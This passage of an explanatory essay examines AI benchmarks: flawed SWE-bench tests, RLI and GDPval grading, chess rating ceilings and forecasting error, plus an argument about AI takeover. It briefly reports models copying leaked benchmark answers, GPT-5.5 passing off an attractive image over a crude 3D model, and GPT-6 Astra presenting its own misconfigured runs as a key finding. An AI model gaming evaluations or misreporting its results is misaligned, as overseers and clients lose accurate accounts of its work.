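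Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to close quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his view that AI capabilities double every three to six months, fast enough to soon make up even a tenfold shortfall. At that pace, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon would grow from 8 minutes to 50 minutes in 8 to 16 months. That estimate assumes that horizons grow as fast by the maintainers' standard as by the tests, and METR's data are too noisy to confirm this. Entropic Thoughts notes that nobody has measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

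### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI asked whether the slow progress near 80% was due to the models or the benchmark. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

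In 49 of these tasks, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 26, the tests covered features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

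The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in an earlier review. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, so the faulty tasks left little room to measure real improvement beyond the best score of 80.9%.

Yet Claude Mythos scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks and passing at least 50 of the faulty ones. Some models may get past the ceiling because their training data included the answers, since the projects' code and fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` setting that the issue did not spell out, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

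OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced some original fixes or task descriptions in detail. OpenAI did not test Claude Mythos, which may have guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions rather than recalled the answers. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because leaked answers can inflate its rivals' scores. However, anyone can check the faulty tests.

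OpenAI's audit seems to conflict with METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a patch. The audit and this check measured different things, since a task can have an unfair test even when a given patch is bad for other reasons, and OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's sample was also small and not random, so its main result may somewhat underestimate how many of the models' patches were mergeable.

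### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

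Some of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements. Others made tasks easier to pass. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A model can therefore fail some broken tasks with good work and pass others with bad work, so the audit does not set a simple upper limit on the score. Leaked answers were also a problem. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

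OpenAI traces the faults to how both benchmarks use pull requests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, often after a long discussion, not to judge every possible solution. A harder benchmark built the same way can raise the measurement ceiling for a while, but it is likely to have the same kinds of fault.

### Too low for ability, too high for usefulness

Strict tests and weak tests distort the score in opposite directions, but the errors don't cancel out. Suppose a model attempts 100 issues and passes the tests on 60. The following split is invented, but its proportions are plausible given the studies above:

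| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Works, and maintainers would merge it | 35 | 11 |
| Works, but needs cleaning up | 15 | 5 |
| Does not work | 10 | 24 |

The model scores 60% on the benchmark. This understates its ability, since it produced working fixes for 66 issues. But maintainers would merge only 46 of its patches, so the score overstates how much finished work it delivers.

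If the next model scores 65%, the extra five passes could be mergeable patches, working patches that still need an hour of cleanup, or fixes the model remembered from its training data. An employer would benefit greatly from the first, somewhat from the second and hardly at all from the third. Better tests could correct the count of working fixes, but it is harder to automate checks of whether a patch is readable and fits the rest of the project. Human reviewers can judge this, but at a much higher cost per task.

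## The Remote Labor Index and GDPval: whole pieces of paid work

Most paid work is not code, and a test program cannot easily check a floor plan or an advertisement. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and GDPval, therefore have people compare an agent's work with a professional's. The same models score very differently on the two. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks, but on only 2.5% of RLI projects.

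### Freelance projects and a reasonable client

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI mostly from work that freelancers had already done for clients. They recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). After filtering these and adding some work from other sources, they had 240 projects in areas such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis.

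Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the deliverable that the professional produced. The agent receives only the brief and the files. One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds from pictures, along with five animations of their features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200.

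Three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. They judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

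The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. To limit undeserved passes, the researchers audited every deliverable the evaluators had accepted.

### Expert tasks and a blind comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. OpenAI based the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. There are 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

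Most tasks involve research and writing, and they take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent receives the request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file.

Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, then pick the better one or declare a tie. The usual headline score adds wins and ties. In February 2026 the highest score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The experts preferred the human's work on the other 26% of tasks.

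If two equally skilled professionals tied 14% of the time, each would score 57% on this measure, so the model scored above parity. But the score does not show whether a client would have accepted the winning work, or how serious the model's faults were when it lost.

### Scores since launch

The best agent on the RLI in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, with an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were mostly cheap, worth a combined $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models' work was approaching that of experts in quality, and that scores were rising roughly linearly over time.

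The rates below come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) ranking, whose latest results date from July 2026. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| System | Automation rate | Projects accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
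| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The ranking has no confidence intervals, but chance matters with counts this small. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

Some of the rise comes from giving agents more time, software and money. In the first round, they had one hour and at most $30 per project, and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The extra time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored under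 4%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same harness, so the difference between their scores probably comes mainly from the model. Fable 5's larger budget partly offset its higher price per token.

If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, the 38 accepted deliverables would have cost about $950 each, compared with an average of about $600 for the human work. The real cost was lower, because most projects stayed under the cap. Even so, the RLI's measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation", is optimistic because it substitutes the agent's cost for the freelancer's wherever the agent succeeded more cheaply, and ignores the money spent on failed attempts. To save that much, a client would have to know in advance which projects the agent could complete for less.

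OpenAI now also uses an internal successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor, but gives neither model's score. The gain therefore cannot be added to the 74% from February.

Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the public GDPval tasks independently, using an AI judge that compares models with one another instead of with experts. It found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. A quality score alone would not show this gain in efficiency.

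### Why the scores are so far apart

Both benchmarks give the agent the context it needs or let it look online, so missing context does not explain the gap. Brand and Burnham contrast them with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work in which the agent has to find the relevant files among unrelated ones. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. The benchmark's makers also revised tasks to make them harder for models, so the unrelated files may not be the main reason for the low scores.

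Brand and Burnham think task length is part of the explanation, but longer tasks aren't consistently harder for models. Models did worse on the two-hour tasks of APEX-Agents than on the seven-hour tasks of GDPval. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. METR's time horizons rely on success rates falling as tasks take humans longer, which holds in coding. Agents on the RLI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

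File types probably matter more. The RLI needed deliverables that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer, so it left out work such as back-end programming and ended up with a lot of video, images and 3D models. GDPval mostly asks for documents and spreadsheets, and current models handle text better than images or three-dimensional space. In the first RLI tests, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and a house's appearance changed between views. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

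Grading also widens the gap, although both benchmarks compare the agent's work with a human's and count ties in the agent's favour. A GDPval judge only has to prefer one piece of work, so an agent's report with a wrong figure can win if the human's report is worse. An RLI evaluator knows which deliverable is the human reference and has to decide whether a client would accept the agent's. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how either benchmark's makers keep judges from relying on superficial qualities.

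An experiment by the Center for AI Safety suggests that appearances can badly mislead an automated judge. The center adjusted an AI judge to accept about 3% of earlier models' deliverables, as human evaluators had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing them than for estimating how much of their work a client would accept.

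In both benchmarks, agents get one brief and submit one set of files, without the questions and feedback that usually pass between a client and a professional. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with near-perfect scores would not automate whole professions, but would change these jobs so that people spend more time delegating and checking work.

### Ten requirements that must all be met

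Suppose a client will accept a piece of work only if it meets all ten requirements in the brief. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, the chance that the work is acceptable is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 99% each, it is 90%. A rise of nine percentage points in the average share of requirements met therefore more than doubles the expected number of acceptable jobs.

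A similar gain achieves almost nothing when the agent is weaker. Going from 50% to 60% per requirement raises the chance of an acceptable deliverable from 0.1% to 0.6%. On the logistic curve used for the ECI, with α = 1 and ten requirements of equal difficulty D, equal steps in capability give these results:

| C − D | Each requirement met | All ten met | Gain in finished jobs, points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
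| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 73% | 4% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 24 |
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 33 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 22 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 10 |

Raising capability from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the share of requirements met, but the client gets only four more finished jobs per hundred. The step from 2 to 3 adds only seven points but produces 33 more finished jobs per hundred. If capability rose steadily, someone who counted only accepted work would see almost no progress at first, then very fast progress, then a levelling-off.

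If every RLI project worked like this, an automation rate of 2.5% would mean that the agent met each requirement 69% of the time, and a rate of 15.8% would mean 83%. To automate half of all projects, the agent would have to meet each requirement 93% of the time. Real projects vary in the number and difficulty of their requirements, so these figures only illustrate how much a modest improvement on each requirement could raise the automation rate.

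Failures are not independent either. An agent that misreads the brief may miss several requirements at once, which, for the same average, leaves more of its other deliverables free of faults. If all ten requirements succeed or fail together, an agent that meets 90% of them on average also completes 90% of jobs. But an agent that always meets nine requirements and never meets the tenth has the same average and completes no jobs, however much better it gets at the first nine.

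As on *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's results from November 2026 show a small lead with partial credit and a much larger one with all-or-nothing grading. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit. Its pass rate was more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's on a set of legal assignments where one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the two tests cover different kinds of work, so the grading may explain only part of the difference between the leads.

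### Research work

Research involves many requirements that are hard to list in advance. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading rubric's items. Yet Epoch would have rejected every result or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it.

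The missing 35% often contained the hardest part. Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

No model passed, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing solved tasks, models will go on failing the test even as they take over more of the job. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that all six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, fell short of the employee standard.

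On ResearchGym, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents also had some strong runs but failed frequently. The Princeton study measured this same gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can handle the programming and still not produce a paper that specialists will accept, much as maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

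### Whether the scores follow general capability

Scores on both benchmarks have risen with general capability over time, but the data are little help in comparing models of similar age. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, or roughly 10 points between the RLI's launch and July 2026. The best RLI automation rate rose 1.7 percentage points by February and another 11.6 by July. A steady rise in capability would produce this kind of acceleration if a project had to meet all of the client's requirements to count as automated, though the better harness also contributed.

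Individual models completed too few RLI projects to show whether completion rises with general capability. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and completed four projects, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 145 and completed two. But GPT-5 also completed only two when Mazeika and colleagues ran it in a different harness. Gemini 3 Pro came out after GPT-5 and completed three, one fewer, which is too small a difference to show that RLI results don't track general capability.

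Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 on both the RLI and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. At least one pair of models therefore ranks in the same order on both tests, even though success rates on the two tests are far apart.

The comparison is not yet possible for the strongest models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the ECI in October, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind at 166. All four came out after the July RLI results. Epoch AI also grades the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page. If Scale AI ran these four models in the same harness with equal budgets, the results would start to show whether models a few ECI points higher at the top complete more work that clients would accept.

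## Chess: a task with a best possible result

Chess has a best possible result, and programmers have measured chess-playing programs, called engines, for decades. Results on freelance work don't show how far above professionals a system could get, because nobody knows what the best possible floor plan or advertisement would look like.

### The value of a game

Chess is a finite game of perfect information. Both players see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and the rules eventually end every game. Any such game has a fixed result under perfect play, called its game-theoretic value.

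In principle, you could find this value by working backwards from the final positions, first labelling each one a win, loss or draw for the player whose turn it is. An earlier position is a win if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins, and otherwise a draw. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position.

With perfect play by both sides, noughts and crosses ends in a draw. So does checkers, which researchers solved in 2007, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes. Chess has far too many positions to be solved this way. Programmers have complete tables of results only for endings with a few pieces. Most experts believe the full game is also a draw, but no one has proved it.

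If they are right, no player, however intelligent, can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. A more intelligent player can still win more games against opponents who make mistakes. An engine can therefore average at most half a point per game against perfect opponents, but up to a full point against weak ones.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

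E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a rating gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. It is 76% for a gap of 200 and 91% for a gap of 400, or ten game points for every one the opponent gets. The formula is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, with the opponent's rating in place of the test's difficulty.

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) recounts that in late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the leading engine, Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo points. A match with 64 wins and 36 losses would give the same gap, although it would be much less one-sided.

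According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the best engines have ratings above 3,600, compared with a human record of 2,882. Under the rating formula, the record holder, Magnus Carlsen, would score fewer than two points per hundred games against them. This is only a rough guide, because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines, and humans by playing other humans.

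### Doubling the thinking time

A chess engine searches through possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions, so with more time it can look further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates ten times the computing power with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Software also improved over those years, so hardware may not explain the whole gain. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small engine gained about 81 points per doubling of search, with nothing else changed.

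The gain shrinks as thinking time increases. *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, reports matches of 3,000 games in which the engine Komodo 9.3 played itself with twice as much time on one side. The first doubling added 144 points, and the next seven added 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51.

Stronger engines also gain less than weaker ones. Rebel13's *time odds matches* (2021) compared 11 engines, including these five:

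| Engine (approximate rating) | Elo gain, 1 to 2 seconds a move | Elo gain, 8 to 16 seconds | Draws, 1 vs 2 seconds | Draws, 8 vs 16 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 112 | 39% | 44% |
| Clover 2.4 (3,200) | 112 | 64 | 58% | 69% |
| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 54 | 65% | 76% |
| Dragon 2.5 (3,650) | 52 | 24 | 76% | 92% |
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 24 | 84% | 89% |

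The pattern has continued in later versions. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), moving from the shortest to the longest of three time controls adds 282 points to Stockfish 11's rating but only 112 to that of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026.

Draw rates don't always rise with strength. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), Stockfish played at three reduced strength settings. It drew 18.8% of games at 1320, 12.7% at 2000 and 24.2% at 2500.

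### What the draws hide

Much of the shrinkage in engines' Elo gains comes from draws, which makes it weaker evidence that engines are approaching perfect play. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the programmer H. G. Muller gives the example of an engine that wins 9.9% of its games, loses 0.1% and draws the rest. Its score of 54.9% corresponds to a lead of only 34 Elo points, even though it wins 99 out of every 100 games that have a winner.

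Rebel13's results show the same pattern. When Stockfish 14 played itself with two seconds a move against one, the score and draw rate imply that the side with more time won 13.4% of games and lost 2.6%, or about five wins per loss. Fruit had fewer than four wins per loss from the same doubling but gained three times as many Elo points. Over all four doublings, wins per loss ranged from 2.2 to 5.2 for Stockfish and from 3.3 to 3.6 for Fruit. Stockfish's ratios are rough because they are based on so few losses, but they don't show that extra time had become useless.

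A harder test can reveal whether the engines still differ. Stockfish's developers start many test games from openings that already favour one side, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. *Useful data*, from the project's wiki, compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in about 36,000 pairs of games for each set of openings:

| Openings | Pairs that ended level | Pairs won by Stockfish 17 | Pairs won by Stockfish 14 | Elo lead |
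|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Roughly balanced | 62% | 13,475 | 131 | 72 |
| Unbalanced | 15% | 30,376 | 195 | 164 |

If both engines played perfectly, every pair would end level in either test. Part of the apparent levelling-off was therefore a measurement ceiling. The developers also express the difference in terms of time, which does not depend on how Elo treats draws. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time in fast games and about 16 times as much in slower ones.

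In endgames, chess engines come closer to a real ceiling, which is perfect play. Access to tables of perfect play for positions with up to six pieces added about 16 points to Stockfish 11's strength but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15's, presumably because the newer engine already plays most of these endings correctly.

### Estimates of the rating of perfect play

Earlier predictions set the ceiling too low. In the 1990s, some people expected every game between top engines to end in a draw once the engines searched 14 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side). Stockfish 14 averaged about 29 plies on a single processor core in Rebel13's tests, and it could still lose.

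The computer scientist Ken Regan offers a more careful estimate in his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He considers it plausible that the best engines, given enough time and a little randomness in their play, would score at least 25% against any possible opponent. The randomness stops an opponent from preparing a trap. By the Elo formula, a player that scores 75% is 191 points stronger than its opponent. If so, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, or higher than the 3800s. Regan treats 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. The estimate depends on the 25% figure, which nobody has proved.

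Regan also extended trends from games between humans. Higher-rated players choose the engine's top move more often, and this trend reaches 100% at a rating above 5,000. But major engines choose the same move only about 75% of the time, so 100% is probably the wrong target. The average size of players' errors shrinks as ratings rise, and that trend reaches zero at 3,193, a rating engines have already passed. The engine used to evaluate the moves is rated only about 3,100 to 3,200, and Regan does not trust these data for ratings above 3,100 without other evidence.

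In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) puts the limit at around 4,000 Elo because a strong enough player could always steer the game to a draw. This is a reason to expect a ceiling, but it does not explain why the ceiling should be 4,000. Much of the article consists of answers from ChatGPT.

There may not be a single rating for perfect play. Kai Laskos, a regular on the computer-chess forum, extrapolated Komodo's results to a limit of 3,700 to 3,800, at which more thinking time would not help. By November 2020, Stockfish 12 had reached about 3,700 in fast games but still lost 13 of 1,390. In a later part of *Doubling of time control*, Laskos gave up on naming a general limit because ratings depend on the openings, the opponents and how draws are treated.

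Laskos pointed out that a program with a complete table of chess positions might rate below many imperfect engines. It would never lose from a drawn position, but it might not choose the moves hardest for a fallible opponent to answer. A program good at setting traps could beat the same opponents repeatedly, and its rating might have no fixed limit.

### Playing without a queen

Odds games, in which one side starts without some of its pieces, show how much an engine can gain from human mistakes. A player who starts without a queen would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent, so extra skill helps that player only if the opponent makes enough mistakes.

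Volunteers have trained versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero for these games. A network starts each game missing a piece and plays against another network that imitates human play, usually for 100,000 to 500,000 games, to learn which moves people are likely to miss. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and other contributors, describes the method. Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers.

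These bots do not always play the theoretically best move. Lichess, the site that hosts the games, says that Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens its position. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves.

In early 2024, the Leela Chess Zero team expected its bot that starts without a rook to perform at 2,300 to 2,500 on the international FIDE scale (*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, 2024). The bot later beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 9.5–4.5 in blitz, with about three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. Nakamura also lost 14–2 to the bot that starts without a knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match of bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, against the bot that starts without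 a queen.

In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games, with Leela playing without a queen and the human without a queenside knight. He estimated that a queen is worth about eight pawns at the start of a game and a knight about three, so Leela started roughly five pawns behind. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2,700, won the prize, with a total score of 20–14.

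More time greatly reduces Leela's advantage. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses to the queenless bot in blitz but wins at slower speeds. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela performed more than 100 Elo points better at the faster time controls, though players' growing experience may explain some of this. Kaufman expects its results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute. Humans make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think, and the missing material then decides the game.

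### From the board to the world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that superior intelligence will be much less of an advantage in long-term planning than in chess. They are responding to the fear that an AI system with its own long-term goals could take control from humanity by planning better than people do.

Barak and Edelman argue that the further ahead a plan reaches, the more it depends on events no one can predict, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They add that people opposing such a system would have their own AI tools for short-term tasks such as programming and security. They therefore expect AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives.

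Barak and Edelman support the first step with cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged 1.2, although the executives earned about three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, executives should come from the very top of the distribution.

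These figures are weak evidence about systems far outside the human range. Executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that cognitive ability may still matter in leadership.

Chess gives a reason to doubt the second step. In the 1990s and 2000s, humans working with engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would now contribute nothing. If the same happened in long-term planning, better tools might not keep people competitive.

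There may also be more room above human performance in other work than in chess. A chess player usually chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a company can invent a product, enter a new market or change how it works. The best chess players had centuries of recorded games and immediate feedback to learn from, and engines still surpassed them by more than 700 rating points. People who run companies or governments get slower and less reliable feedback, so they may be further from the best possible decisions.

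But having more options makes good strategies harder to learn. As Barak and Edelman point out, a chess program can return to a position and try another move, whereas a company cannot repeat a merger under identical conditions. Leela's odds bots needed hundreds of thousands of games to learn to exploit human mistakes. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing" (Mind Matters, 2021). In chess and Go, for instance, both players can see every piece.

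The size of the remaining gains therefore depends on the task. Once an expense claim is correct, it cannot be improved. Physics limits how good a battery can be, but the best possible design may be far better than today's. A reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one area in which elaborate planning gives it a significant advantage. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that such an advantage is less likely in very long-range strategy, but does not rule it out elsewhere.

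## Forecasting world events: error that no forecaster can remove

Unlike a chess player, someone forecasting an election sees only part of the situation, and chance can decide a close result. Even the best possible forecaster will therefore sometimes be wrong. If skilled people already make few errors beyond the unavoidable ones, a more intelligent system can do only slightly better.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better. In many other areas, they write in a passage quoted by the newsletter Noahpinion, the "irreducible error" is high and people are already close to it. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting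 geopolitical events such as elections. They think this is particularly true of teams, and especially of people with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuasion.

### Splitting a forecast's error

The Princeton study's predictability metric is based on the Brier score, the squared error (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

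Suppose the event has a true chance q. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error. It doesn't contain p, so no choice of forecast can change it. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, and skill can bring it down to zero. For an event with a 70% chance:

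| Forecast | Irreducible error | Forecaster's own error | Expected Brier score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.65 removes 94% of the forecaster's own error but lowers the Brier score by only 15%. Moving to the perfect forecast of 0.7 lowers it by another 1%. Good forecasters' scores are therefore close together, and luck easily hides the differences. On questions like this one, a forecaster who says 0.7 would have to answer more than 1,300 before their expected lead over one who says 0.65 reached twice its standard error.

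A small lead can still be valuable. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract is priced at 65 cents but the event has a 70% chance of happening, a buyer who knows this would make almost 8% per bet on average, before fees.

### How information moves the floor

The chance q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose public information gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, and a private poll will change this to either 95% or 45%, with equal probability. Without the poll, the irreducible error is 0.21. With it, the error is 0.0475 if the chance rises and 0.2475 if it falls, or 0.1475 on average. The poll therefore lowers the irreducible error by an average of 0.0625, which is 25 times what a forecaster without the poll could gain by moving from 0.65 to 0.7.

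Someone who said 70% in every such race would be perfectly calibrated, because 70% of those candidates win. But a better-informed forecaster could separate the likely winners from the doubtful ones, so good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the limit of accuracy.

AI systems can read public information that people have no time for, which complicates the claim that people are already near the irreducible error. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples from Preseen's agent, which interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. People may be close to the lowest error possible given what they can read in a week, but that minimum is lower for a system that reads far more.

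### ForecastBench

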